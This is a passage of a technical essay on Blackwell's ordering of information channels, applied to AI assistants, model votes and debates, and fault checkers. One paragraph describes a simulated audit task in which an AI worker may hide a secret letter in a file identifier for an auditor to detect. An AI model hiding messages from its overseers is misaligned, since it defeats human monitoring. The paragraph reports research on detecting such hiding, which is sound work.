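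P depends on the world and on who is asking, so it can't be determined from the model alone. Estimating it requires cases where the true state is known. Suppose that three quarters of users' photographs show the mushroom's gills, and that an assistant is right 90% of the time with these photographs and 50% of the time with the rest. It is then right 80% of the time overall, but if every user photographed the gills, it would be right 90% of the time. A channel therefore describes a system together with a population of questions, and a ranking found for one population may fail for another. For some questions, such as whether a new policy will work, there may be no cases with known answers.

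We can't avoid this work by treating the model's word probabilities as the probabilities of the states. Dixon's example is a medical triage system with three states, which are urgent, routine, and too little information. Given one prompt, the model assigns 38% to the phrase "urgent review" and 17% to "immediate escalation". A reworded prompt with the same evidence changes these to 20% and 35%. Both pairs add up to 55%, but the probability that the case is urgent, given the evidence, is 60%. To get from 55% to 60%, we need reference cases. We also need them if the model writes "the probability is 70%", because that statement is just another text.

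Adding the probabilities of the two phrases treats them as one answer, which is a garbling. This loses no information if the ratio between the probabilities is the same in every state. But if the model tends to write "immediate escalation" about the worse cases, and the states distinguish those cases from the others, the recipient loses information.

Counting texts won't work, because long texts hardly ever recur. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a predictor to estimate the probability of each state from the text and treat its output as the posterior. They apply this to radiologists' written reports about chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish the state. If the predictor were exact, replacing the text with its output would lose nothing of value, just as nothing of value is lost when Blackwell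 replaces answers with posteriors.

A real predictor will miss some of the information in the text, so its output is a garbling of the text. If the predictor is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, the values calculated from it may be too low but never too high, apart from sampling error. But one system may still appear to dominate another only because the predictor extracts information more accurately from the first system's prose.

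In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invent the world that the texts describe, so they don't need to estimate P. In one of their three simulated settings, an auditor must judge whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a 16-letter file identifier. There are about 4 × 10²² possible identifiers, but the letters in all but one position cancel out of the calculation. The exact probability of each state given each memo follows from the rules of the simulation. The drawback is that the questions are artificial.

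### Cutting an answer down

If software has access only to an assistant's text and passes on part of it, its rule is a noise matrix and its output is a garbling of the text. This holds regardless of how often the assistant writes each possible text. Examples include cutting a report to "yes" or "no", rounding a stated probability, blacking out passages, and replacing the text with the closest item on a fixed menu.

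A garbling of a garbling is also a garbling of the original. If each limit works on the output of the previous one, the whole series is ordered, and every recipient does at least as well with a looser limit as with a tighter one. For example, the audit memos of Dai and colleagues give either the exact secret letter, a range of about four letters that contains it, or a range of about eight. Each wider range follows from the narrower one, and the lowest error rate any auditor could achieve rises from 1.9% to 7.4% to 14.5%.

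Two limits on the same text need not be ranked against each other, though. Suppose an assistant gives the probability that a mushroom is edible as 95%, 70%, 30% or 5%, each equally often, and that these figures are calibrated. We can cut its report to two possible answers in different places, with the following values for the quiz player and the forager from the earlier examples:

| What the recipient sees | Quiz player | Forager |
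|---|---|---|
| The exact probability | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| "Above 50%" or "below 50%" | 0.825 | 0 |
| "Above 90%" or "below 90%" | 0.725 | 0.175 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |

The exact probability dominates both cuts, but neither cut dominates the other. The quiz player only needs to know which state is more likely, but the forager needs to pick out the mushrooms that are almost certainly safe, and "above 50%" doesn't separate these from mushrooms that are only 70% likely to be safe.

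Rounding has the same problem. The figures 36% and 39% both become 40% when rounded to the nearest 10%, but they become 25% and 50% when rounded to the nearest 25%. The second rounding separates two cases that the first merges, so we can't assume that it is a garbling of the first, even though its steps are larger. Rounding the already rounded figure to the nearest 25% would guarantee that the result is a garbling of the first.

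We also can't rank reports by their length. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the example of a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. An AI agent that has read the list of providers can report whether one named provider is available, or whether any provider is. Both reports are accurate and one bit long. A "yes" in the first report lets the planner book that provider at once, while a "no" in the second means that no booking is possible. Neither report can be worked out from the other, so neither dominates.

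### When a restricted answer is not a garbling

All this depends on the rule having no information about the state beyond the original answer. Redaction is a garbling if the censor uses only the text to decide what to remove. If the censor knows which claims are true and blacks out only those, each redaction reveals that the claim beneath it is true.

Summaries raise the same issue, because a language model that rewrites a report may add something from its training. Dai and colleagues give two conditions under which a rewritten text is exactly as informative as the facts it presents. First, the text must be independent of the outcome given those facts, which is enough to make it a garbling of them. Second, a reader must be able to recover the facts from the text, so that nothing is lost. Their memos meet both conditions because they come from a template with a fixed phrase for each fact.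 Dai and colleagues note that prose from a language model would have to meet the same conditions.

A summariser can add some outside knowledge without violating the first condition. Suppose a report describes a mushroom's white gills and swollen base, and the summariser adds that this combination usually means a poisonous species. If it adds this whenever a report describes these features, the summary is still a garbling, because a recipient who knew how the features relate to the states would have drawn the same conclusion from the report. Blackwell's theorem assumes that recipients know this, though real readers often don't. But if the summariser recognises the photograph from a news story about a poisoning, it has information about this particular mushroom that was not in the report. The summary may then be better than the report for some recipients, or even for all.

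A limit can also change how the system works out its answer. Cutting a full answer to one word is certain to produce a garbling of it, but asking for one word in the first place might not. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a small model may need to write down its intermediate steps, and that a rigid output format can get in the way of this.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) measured how requiring answers in JSON, a structured format that software can read, affects accuracy. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. In other tests, the smaller Claude Haiku lost 36 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% whatever the format. The paper's explanation is that a model working near its limit has less capacity left for the format.

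*The Format Tax* (2026) finds that most of the accuracy loss comes from requesting the format in the prompt, before any software blocks tokens that would break it. Letting the model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovers accuracy. This order also makes the formatted answer a garbling of the free one.

In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), however, models whose software enforced the format did consistently better than models without enforcement when both had the same prompt and the same expected format. A restriction during generation can therefore lower or raise a channel's value, and which one happens has to be measured.

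### Votes and debates among models

Developers often ask several models the same question and combine the answers by majority vote or by having the models debate. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent decision making* that both procedures produce garblings of the models' pooled private information, by which they mean everything each model has learned or observed.

By definition, each vote depends only on one model's information and perhaps some chance, so apart from chance, the result depends only on the models' pooled information. In a debate, each model finishes the first round with its own information and the others' opinions, which were based on their information. Its revised opinion therefore also depends only on the pool, and the same is true in every later round, whatever the rules of the debate.

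Suppose three mushroom assistants are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time. A quiz player who sees all three votes can do no better than follow the majority, so hiding the count doesn't hurt the player. The forager gets 0.188 from the majority answer but 0.236 from the full count, by eating only when all three assistants answer "edible". When the vote is two to one for "edible", the mushroom has only an 80% chance of being edible, which is too low for the forager to eat it.

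The theorem places voting and debate below the same upper limit, but it doesn't rank them against each other. Zhang and colleagues tested both with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On formal logic questions, a two-round debate in which every model saw all the others' answers scored 71%, compared with 62% for a majority vote. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, a two-round debate run through a central model scored 77%, compared with 80% for the vote. A debate's full transcript does dominate a majority vote on the opening answers if the models start by stating their votes, because anyone with the transcript can count them. The debate's final verdict doesn't necessarily dominate that vote, because the original count may be impossible to recover from the verdict.

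The theorem also doesn't cover models that look things up during the debate. Ao and colleagues distinguish two ways a further step can improve a decision. Rechecking the same reports can bring a planner closer to the lowest risk those reports allow, while reading a new record can lower that minimum. A debate may therefore improve on the models' first answers without adding information, if the models had used their information poorly. If the models also search the web, what they find has to count as part of the pool.

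As a practical alternative, Zhang and colleagues estimate each model's probabilities for the possible answers, multiply them together and rescale the results to sum to 1. This product had the highest accuracy on all six of their benchmarks, including 73.7% on formal logic. With equal prior probabilities, it is the correct pooled posterior if the models' private information is independent given the true answer. Otherwise it can be badly overconfident. If two 80% assistants both answer "edible", the product is about 94%, which is correct if their mistakes are independent. If the second assistant is a copy of the first, the correct figure is still 80%, and a forager who trusts the product will eat when it isn't worth the risk.

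Models trained on much the same text are somewhere between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat independence as an idealisation. The product is a function of the models' outputs, so it is also a garbling of the pool. Without independence, the theorem gives no reason to expect the product to beat a vote or a debate, and the evidence for it comes from the benchmark results.

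### The choice of states

An assistant's table depends on the list of states. For mushrooms, the states could be "edible" and "poisonous", or they could be individual species. If one assistant dominates another when the states are species, it also dominates when the states are only edible and poisonous. Each row of the coarser table is an average of rows of the finer one, weighted by how common each species is. The weights are the same for both assistants, so the noise matrix that turns one fine table into the other also turns one coarse table into the other. This also follows because people who care only about edibility are among the recipients who agreed on the finer comparison.

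The reverse doesn't hold. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives examples, one of which we can adapt to mushrooms. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of mushroom: bland edible, delicious edible and poisonous. The cautious assistant from earlier answers "edible" for a random half of the edible mushrooms, regardless of kind, and "poisonous" for everything else. A botanical assistant answers "edible" for every bland mushroom and "poisonous" for the other two kinds, because it can't tell them apart.

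If the only states are edible and poisonous, the two assistants have identical tables. Each answers "edible" for half of the edible mushrooms and none of the poisonous ones. But they differ in value to a gourmet who gains 1 from eating a delicious mushroom, gains nothing from a bland one and loses 1 from a poisonous one. The gourmet using the cautious assistant eats whenever it answers "edible" and gets a delicious mushroom one time in six, for a value of 1/6. The botanical assistant is worth nothing to the gourmet, because its "edible" always means a bland mushroom and its "poisonous" leaves the delicious and poisonous kinds equally likely. Someone who wants only bland mushrooms, perhaps to make dye, would prefer the botanical assistant.

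If we randomly flip 1% of the cautious assistant's answers, the botanical assistant even becomes strictly better on edibility. The gourmet still does better with the cautious assistant, getting about 0.163 compared with zero from the botanical one.

An evaluator who finds that one assistant dominates another on edibility has established that ranking just for users who care about nothing else. To cover everyone, the states must distinguish every difference that affects a user's payoff. Finer states need more reference cases, and they can remove pairs from the ranking but never add any, which is one reason ranked pairs can be scarce.

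Rauh and colleagues also use the same example to show, more surprisingly, that randomizing what an assistant sees can make its answers more useful to some recipients. The cautious assistant behaves as if someone had replaced each edible mushroom with a randomly chosen edible one before the botanical assistant saw it. Such a replacement never increases mutual information, a standard measure of how much the answers reduce uncertainty about the state on average. Here it lowers mutual information from about 0.92 bits to 0.25, but the gourmet still gains because "edible" no longer means "bland".

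### Does the ordering describe what an AI knows?

Some work on AI safety has looked to Blackwell's ordering for a definition of knowledge, with the aim of finding out what an AI system knows without having to trust its answers. One researcher, discussing the results of Rauh and colleagues, imagined a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owners might want to switch it off if it had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, but they would worry less if it had only stored recordings from which someone could work out the psychology. The researcher suspected that knowledge consists of keeping the information that is useful for the widest range of goals, and the ordering gives a precise meaning to being useful for every goal.

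A reader of that discussion objected that the results are not really paradoxical. The claim that the botanical assistant is at least as good applies to payoffs that depend only on edibility, while the claim that the cautious one can be better applies to payoffs that depend on the species, as the gourmet's do, so the two claims don't conflict. The reader also saw little point in the example of the swapped mushrooms, because the assistant doesn't give its answers in the world where they are swapped.

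The reader's broader objection is more damaging to the ordering as an account of knowledge. Since the ordering allows every possible payoff, any piece of information is useful to somebody, and the ordering can't separate what matters from what doesn't. For example, if the robot vacuum cleaner computes its model of psychology from its recordings alone, the model is a garbling of the recordings, so the recordings rank at least as high, even though the model is what would worry the owners. The ordering compares what an ideal recipient could extract and doesn't measure how much of the extraction the robot has already done. Restricting the payoffs or the computing power might help, but the reader noted that one could make the same repairs to ordinary measures of information.

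In a survey of Blackwell's theorems and their uses in AI, Paxton treats the ordering as a model of knowledge and concludes that an AI whose picture of the world is a garbling of reality will make suboptimal decisions whatever its objective. This is too strong, because garbling does no harm to someone whose best action doesn't depend on the missing detail, such as the quiz player who hears only "above 50%" or "below 50%".

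## How often are two channels incomparable, and why?

Two channels can be equally accurate and carry the same amount of information and still be incomparable. Among pairs of channels drawn at random, a third are incomparable when there are two states and two answers, and 35 in 36 are incomparable when there are three of each. When there are more states than answers, almost no pair can be ranked.

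### Two fault checkers

Suppose two AI systems, C and D, inspect machine parts, half of which are faulty. C flags every faulty part and half of the sound ones. D flags half of the faulty parts and no sound ones. D has the same table as the cautious mushroom assistant, with "faulty" in place of "edible". Swapping faulty with sound and flagged with unflagged turns D's table into C's.

Both checkers are right 75% of the time, and both carry 0.311 bits of mutual information. Before an inspection, the uncertainty about a part is 1 bit. A pass from C removes all of it, while a flag leaves 0.918 bits. Since C flags three parts in four, 0.689 bits remain on average. The calculation for D is the same with flags and passes exchanged.

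No noise matrix turns C into D or D into C. Let a be the probability that the noise leaves a flag unchanged, and b the probability that it changes a pass into a flag. To turn C into D, a must be 1/2, because C flags every faulty part and D flags half of them. C flags half of the sound parts and D flags none, so a/2 + b/2 must be 0. Then b would be −1/2, which is not a probability. To turn D into C, b must be 1/2, because D passes every sound part and C flags half of them. D flags half of the faulty parts and C flags all of them, so a/2 + b/2 must be 1. Then a would be 3/2, which is not a probability either.

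By Blackwell's theorem, each checker must therefore have a recipient who prefers it. Threshold recipients, who replace the part when the posterior probability p of a fault reaches t, are enough to show this. The table gives the average of max(p − t, 0).

| Threshold t | No checker | Checker C | Checker D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

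A brake maker might have a threshold of 0.2, because a missed fault costs four times as much as a needless replacement. Without a checker, the brake maker replaces every part. A pass from C proves that a part is sound and saves the replacement, which is worth 0.05 on average. A pass from D still leaves a one-in-three chance of a fault, so the brake maker replaces the part anyway and gains nothing from D. Someone with a threshold of 0.8, for whom replacing a sound part is the costlier mistake, gains 0.05 from D but nothing from C, because a flag from C raises the probability of a fault only to two thirds.

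Two channels are incomparable if one recipient does better with the first and another does better with the second. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (Hartline and Johnsen, 2021) uses the same inference in auction design, where one information structure is better for raising revenue and the other is better for maximising the winner's value minus the payments.

The conflict between C and D also follows from symmetry. Swapping the two states turns C into D, apart from the labels on the answers, which never affect a channel's rank. If C dominated D, then D would also dominate C, and the two would be equally good for everyone, which they aren't. Rauh and colleagues give a similar pair with milder errors, in which each channel always identifies one state and misses the other 10% of the time. If the states are equally likely, a recipient who earns 2 for identifying the first and 1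 for identifying the second gets an average of 1.45 from the channel that never misses the first state and 1.4 from the other. Exchanging the states on which a channel makes its mistakes usually changes its rank.

The checkers are not equivalent, so their tie at 0.311 bits proves that they are incomparable. If one channel's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of another's and the two distributions differ, the first channel carries strictly more mutual information, because the entropy function curves everywhere. Two channels with the same mutual information are therefore either equivalent or incomparable. A tie on accuracy is weaker evidence of incomparability, because the quiz player's payoff has straight stretches. A channel can dominate another and only match its accuracy, as two independent answers did with one answer earlier.

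### One confident answer is enough

C and D are incomparable because each can produce a posterior that no garbling of the other can. With an even prior, the probability of a fault is 0 or 2/3 after an answer from C, and 1/3 or 1 after an answer from D. If D were a garbling of C, each of D's posteriors would be a weighted average of C's. No weighted average of 0 and 2/3 is as high as 1, the posterior after D's flag, so D isn't a garbling of C. Likewise, C isn't a garbling of D, because no weighted average of 1/3 and 1 is as low as 0, the posterior after C's pass.

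The *convex hull* of a channel's posteriors is the set of all their weighted averages. If one channel dominates another, its hull must contain the other's. With two states, the hull is the interval from the lowest posterior to the highest, which is 0 to 2/3 for C and 1/3 to 1 for D. Neither interval contains the other, so neither channel dominates the other.

Dominance therefore fails as soon as one answer leaves the recipient surer of some state than any answer from the rival can, however rare that answer is. Suppose one checker is right 99% of the time in each state, while a second flags only one in a thousand faulty parts but never flags a sound one. The first checker never raises the probability of a fault above 99%, while a flag from the second raises it to 100%, so the first does not dominate. Recipients with thresholds above 0.99 do better with the second checker, but their gain is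 tiny. At a threshold of 0.995, the second checker is worth 0.0000025 and the first is worth nothing. This is still enough to rule out dominance, because the ordering requires every recipient to do at least as well with the dominant checker, regardless of how much is at stake.

Channels can also be incomparable when one hull contains the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example with two systems that estimate the probability that a medical image shows cancer. The first gives 100% one time in six, 0% one time in six, and 50% the rest of the time. The second gives 21% half the time and 79% the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have a *resolution* of 1/12. Resolution is the variance of the posteriors, and it is one part of a standard accuracy score for probabilities.

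The sometimes-certain system's posteriors have the wider convex hull, so its rival can't dominate it. It is also more valuable at a treatment threshold of 25% (0.292 compared with 0.269). But at a threshold of 50%, it is worth only 0.083, while the rival, whose answers are always informative, is worth 0.144. Checkers C and D have the same resolution as these two systems, 1/12. Resolution is the variance of the posteriors, and a mean-preserving spread that changes the posteriors always raises it, just as it raises mutual information. So no two of these four systems can be ranked.

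Whether two channels are comparable can also depend on what else the recipient knows. Adding the same independent source to both never undoes a ranking, as we saw with the field guide, but *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that it can make incomparable channels comparable. So two assistants may be incomparable for people who rely on an assistant alone but comparable for people who also consult a particular reference book. The result covers channels in which no answer completely rules out a state. C and D remain incomparable because, as long as the added source never settles the question by itself, only someone with D can ever be certain that a part is faulty and only someone with C can be certain that it is sound.

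### Counting the garblings

Economists often say that many pairs of channels can't be ranked. *Weighted Garbling* calls the ordering "quite demanding" for this reason. We can test the claim by counting how many channels a given channel dominates.

A channel with n states and m answers has n(m − 1) free parameters, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. Let P and Q be the tables of two such channels. Q is a garbling of P when Q = PM for some noise matrix M (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014, *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*). Each of M's m rows also sums to 1, so M has m(m − 1) free parameters. The garblings of P therefore form a set of at most m(m − 1) dimensions inside a space of n(m − 1) dimensions.

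When there are more states (n) than answers (m), the garblings of a channel P have too few dimensions to fill the space of channels. With three states and two answers, for example, each channel is a point in a cube, and its coordinates are the probabilities of a flag in each state. The garblings of P form a flat sheet in that cube. The sheet has no volume, so a channel picked at random from the cube will almost never be on it, and nearly every pair of channels is incomparable.

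The hull gives the same result. With three states, the posteriors lie in a triangle. A channel with two answers has only two posteriors, so its hull is a line segment, and it can dominate a rival only if the rival's posteriors fall exactly on that segment. Dominance failed in this way for the two systems that diagnosed plants. The constraint comes from the number of answers the dominating channel has. If users care about three or more states, an assistant limited to "yes" or "no" will almost certainly dominate nothing except its own garblings.

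When n equals m, the dimensions match, and we can ask what share of all channels are garblings of P. Multiplying by P squeezes the set of all noise matrices, which here is the same as the set of all channels, into a smaller copy of itself. The determinant of P measures how much each free column shrinks, and there are m − 1 of these columns, so

$$\text{share of channels that are garblings of }P=|\det P|^{\,m-1}$$

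With two states and two answers, each channel is a point in the unit square, whose horizontal axis is the probability of flagging a faulty part and whose vertical axis is the probability of flagging a sound one. The garblings of C fill the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 1/2), (1, 1) and (0, 1/2), which has an area of 1/2. C is therefore at least as good as half of all two-answer channels, and D is at least as good as a different half.

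If a checker flags faulty parts with probability a and sound parts with probability b, the determinant is a − b. Suppose a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The average of |a − b| is then 1/3, so a second random channel is a garbling of the first with probability 1/3, and the first is a garbling of the second with the same probability. Both happen only when the channels are equivalent, which has probability zero. Two thirds of pairs are therefore comparable, and the remaining third are incomparable.

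With three states and three answers, the share is the square of the determinant. We draw each row of the table uniformly from all triples of probabilities that sum to 1. The average of the square of an entry is then 1/6, and the average of the product of two different entries in a row is 1/12. When the rows of a square table are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average squared determinant is n! times the determinant of the table of these averages:

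$$E\big[(\det P)^2\big]=3!\cdot\det\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac16&\tfrac1{12}&\tfrac1{12}\\[2pt]\tfrac1{12}&\tfrac16&\tfrac1{12}\\[2pt]\tfrac1{12}&\tfrac1{12}&\tfrac16\end{pmatrix}=6\cdot\frac1{432}=\frac1{72}$$

Either channel may be the better one, so we double this and get 1/36. Adding one state and one answer cuts the share of comparable pairs from about 67% to less than 3%.

An assistant that writes free text has far more possible answers than there are states, so the parameter count doesn't rule out dominance, but the hull condition still can. Suppose there are two states and many answers, and two channels are drawn uniformly at random. The highest posterior is about equally likely to come from either channel, and the same is true, almost independently, of the lowest. Dominance requires both to come from the same channel, so at most about half of the pairs can be ranked.

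### Real systems are not random draws

Most uniformly drawn channels are poor, with an average accuracy of about 67% in the two-state case even after we relabel the answers in the most favourable way, and a good channel is likely to dominate a poor one. For example, a fault checker that is right 90% of the time in each state has a determinant of 0.8, so it dominates 80% of uniformly drawn two-answer channels. But the checkers it actually competes with will also be good, because people don't choose a checker's error rates at random.

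A simpler approximation works for accurate systems with as many answers as states. If all errors are rare and roughly similar in size, one system dominates another only if it makes every kind of mistake no more often than the other. With two states there are two kinds of mistake, false alarms and misses. If the error rates were independent and came from the same distribution, one of the two systems would be better on both kinds half of the time. The chance of one system being better on every kind would fall to 1 in 32 with three states, which have six kinds of mistake, and to 1 in 2,048 with four states, which have twelve. The three-state figure for random channels is similar, at 1 in 36, so poor channels aren't the only reason comparable pairs are rare.

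Independence is also unrealistic, and dependence between error rates can make pairs either more or less likely to be comparable. If a newer model is better than an older one at everything, all of its error rates are lower, and the pair is comparable. But if two developers start from similar models and one tunes for fewer misses while the other tunes for fewer false alarms, the error rates move in opposite directions, and the pair is incomparable. C and D are an extreme case of such tuning. We therefore have to measure how often real systems can be ranked. The counts do show that the answer should depend heavily on the number of states, and finer states can only remove pairs from the ranking.

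### An exact test for square channels

Comparing the hulls is enough when the dominating channel has as many answers as there are states and none of them is redundant. The rival can have any finite number of answers. Liu calls this the finite simplex theorem. A simplex is an interval, a triangle or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions, and here its corners are the dominating channel's posteriors.

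The proof also produces the noise. Each point inside a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in only one way. Let λ(y | z) be the weight on the corner for answer y when the rival's answer is z. Then the noise matrix is

$$M(z\mid y)=\frac{\Pr(z)\,\lambda(y\mid z)}{\Pr(y)}$$

where Pr(z) and Pr(y) are the overall probabilities of the two answers. The rows must sum to 1 for this to be a noise matrix, and they do. Both channels' posteriors average to the same prior, and there is only one way to write the prior as an average of the corners, so the weights on each corner must add up to the frequency of that answer. Without this uniqueness, the frequencies could fail to match, as they did for the sometimes-certain system and its rival.

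For example, suppose a part can be sound, slightly faulty or badly faulty, all equally likely. A checker names the right state 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Its three posteriors give 80% to one state and 10% to each of the others. The triangle with these posteriors as corners contains exactly the posteriors that give every state at least 10%. By the theorem, the checker therefore dominates a rival if and only if the rival's answers never push the probability of any state below 10%.

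The 80% checker dominates a rival that is right 70% of the time with its mistakes evenly spread, because that rival's answers never take the probability of any condition below 15%. It does not dominate a rival that is right only half of the time but never calls a badly faulty part sound, because that rival's answer "sound" takes the probability of a bad fault to zero. The determinant of the 80% checker's table is 0.49, so about 24% (0.49²) of all three-answer channels pass the test and are dominated by it.

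*Weighted Garbling* credits an earlier version of this result to Wu in 2023, and Liu adds some extensions. If the dominating channel has fewer answers than there are states, the test still works, but the rival's posteriors must also lie on the same line or plane as the channel's own. If it has more answers than states, some posteriors can be written as averages of the channel's own in several ways, and the test is no longer sufficient in general, so we have to go back to the linear program.

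Another of Liu's results covers a monitor that watches for an unlimited list of failure modes. When failure i occurs, the monitor names it with some fixed probability. Otherwise, including when nothing is wrong, it issues a report drawn at random from one fixed distribution. Each report changes the likelihood of failure i relative to no failure by a factor that has a lowest and a highest possible value. The monitor dominates a rival if each of the rival's answers meets two conditions. First, the answer's factor for every failure is at least the monitor's lowest. Second, when each factor is expressed as a fraction of the distance from the monitor's lowest value to its highest, the fractions for all the failures add up to at most 1. An evaluator could check both conditions from the error rates alone. Liu's paper also uses the two plant-diagnosis channels to study repeated answers, which belong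 with the looser orderings.

### What lies above and below an incomparable pair

If neither C nor D dominates the other, we might look for a third channel that dominates both with as little extra information as possible. Bertschinger and Rauh show that when there are two states, such a least channel always exists, and every other channel that dominates both C and D also dominates it.

We can construct it from the two parallelograms in the unit square. Any channel that dominates both must be able to reach every point in either parallelogram, and every point on a line between two of these. The smallest region that satisfies this is the hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (1, 1/2), (1, 1), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1/2). Going along its lower edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), we take three steps, and each step gives the probabilities of one answer in the two states:

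| Answer | Faulty part | Sound part |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly faulty" | 1/2 | 0 |
| "Unsure" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Certainly sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

This channel reveals the state half the time and otherwise returns "unsure". Treating "unsure" as a flag gives C, and treating it as a pass gives D. Running both checkers provides the same information as this channel. A part is faulty if both flag it and sound if both pass it. If only C flags it, the chance of a fault is still 50%.

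For most pairs of sources, the value of having both depends on how their mistakes are related. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) considers a recipient who doesn't know this relationship. It finds that with two states, the most the recipient can guarantee from several sources is the value of the least informative channel that dominates them all. If the recipient also has only two actions, that is no more than the value of the best single source.

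In their example, a health agency has one study of cough and one of fever, and must decide whether to give a treatment that helps Covid patients but harms flu patients. Relying on cough guarantees 8.5, relying on fever guarantees 6.5, and no way of combining them guarantees more than 8.5. If the agency also has a flu treatment, using one symptom for both decisions guarantees 15, while using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. Similarly, someone who must make one decision at a threshold of 0.2 and another at 0.8 gains 0.05 in total from either fault checker alone and 0.10 from both.

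The overlap of the two parallelograms gives the greatest channel that both C and D dominate. The overlap has corners (0, 0), (2/3, 1/3), (1, 1) and (1/3, 2/3), so this channel is a checker that is right two thirds of the time in each state. Even if we don't know which of the two checkers a recipient has, we know they are at least as well off as they would be with this weaker one, whatever they want.

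Neither construction is reliable with three or more states. With three states, the region that a two-action recipient can reach is a solid inside a cube, with one axis for each state. In two dimensions, any suitable region that is unchanged by a half turn about its centre belongs to some channel, and its edges give the channel's answers. In three dimensions, each face of the solid must have this symmetry too. A triangle lacks this symmetry, so a solid with triangular faces can't belong to any channel.

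Bertschinger and Rauh give an example with three states and two channels. Each channel always rules out one false state and leaves the other two at odds of 2 to 1, but whichever state is ruled out, the channels differ on which of the other two is more likely. The overlap of their solids has triangular faces, which no channel's solid can have. Each point in the overlap represents a yes-or-no channel that both channels dominate, so the solid of a greatest channel below the pair would have to fill the overlap exactly, and no such channel exists. The corners of the overlap give a finite collection of yes-or-no channels, and a least channel above this collection would also need the overlap as its solid, so the collection has no least channel above it. If every two channels had a least channel above them, we could build one for any finite collection by adding its members one at a time, so some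 pair must lack one.

Three states also allow disagreements that recipients with two actions would never notice. In another of Bertschinger and Rauh's examples, which we can adapt to machines, exactly one of three components is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one. One checker identifies the faulty component half of the time and otherwise says nothing. Another always clears one of the two sound components, chosen at random. Everyone with only two options does at least as well with the checker that identifies faults. But an engineer who must pick one of the three components to keep in service, gaining 1 if it is sound and losing 5 if it is faulty, can always pick the cleared one and gain 1. With the other checker, the engineer gains 1 half of the time and expects to lose 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh give −2 for this figure, which doesn't affect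 the ranking.)

When a question has three or more states, there may be no single smallest improvement on two incomparable assistants that would satisfy the users of both. A developer who wanted to replace both with one system, without leaving any user worse off, could face several minimal designs, none of which dominates the others, and would have to know something about the users to choose between them.

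## Do more informative answers influence the recipient more?

Someone worried about an oracle's power may want to rank its answers by influence instead of usefulness. Influence could mean how far answers move people's beliefs, how often they change people's actions, or how far an adviser with its own aim can push the outcome. A channel that dominates another moves beliefs at least as far on average and lets an adviser push the outcome at least as far, but it may change people's actions less often.

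### How far beliefs move

With an even prior, each answer from the 80% mushroom assistant moves the probability of edible by 0.3, and each answer from its 65% garbling moves it by 0.15. A dominating channel moves beliefs at least as far on average, for every prior, because the distance between the posterior and the prior is a convex function of the posterior, just as a recipient's best expected payoff is. The same holds for the squared distance and for the reduction in uncertainty in bits.

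Other measures of movement can rank a noisier assistant higher. According to *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026), the average of a function of the posterior respects Blackwell's ordering exactly when the function is convex. Counting how often an answer moves the recipient's belief at all means averaging a function that is not convex. By this count, an assistant that reveals the state half the time and otherwise says "unsure" scores 50%. If we replace each "unsure" with "edible" or "poisonous" by coin toss, every answer moves the belief by 0.25, and the score rises to 100% even though we have only added noise. The average distance stays at 0.25, while the average squared distance falls from 0.125 to 0.0625.

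None of these measures gives the direction of influence. A recipient's average posterior equals their prior, so they never expect an answer to move their belief one way on average, but an onlooker with a different prior does. Suppose an expert who is 90% sure that a mushroom is edible watches someone who starts at 50% consult an assistant. The expert expects the recipient's probability of edible to average 54% with the 65% channel, 64% with the 80% assistant and 90% with a perfect one. A sceptic who starts at 10% expects 46%, 36% and 10%. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this pattern roughly holds in general, with each of two people who have different priors expecting a more informative channel to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. Two people on opposite sides of a question could therefore both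 welcome a better channel because each expects it to move the other towards their own view.

### How often the action changes

Suppose a forager finds a mushroom that, if poisonous, causes only a stomach ache. Eating an edible one is worth 2 and eating a poisonous one is worth −3, so the forager eats when the probability that it is edible is at least 0.6. With an even prior, the forager never eats without an answer, but eats half the time if an assistant always reveals whether the mushroom is edible.

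We garble the perfect assistant's answers by leaving every "edible" alone and changing two thirds of the "poisonous" answers to "edible". The forager then hears "edible" five times in six, and the posterior probability of edibility after hearing it is 0.5/(5/6) = 0.6, which is just high enough for the forager to eat.

| Answers | Posteriors (how often) | Forager eats | Value to the forager |
|---|---|---|---|
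| None | 0.5 (always) | 0% | 0 |
| Garbled | 0.6 (5/6), 0 (1/6) | 83% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1 (1/2), 0 (1/2) | 50% | 1 |

The garbled answers change the forager's action more often than full disclosure does, yet they are worth nothing to the forager, because eating and leaving the mushroom have the same expected payoff at the threshold of 0.6. The frequency of eating is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Such a function isn't convex, so more informative answers don't always make eating more frequent.

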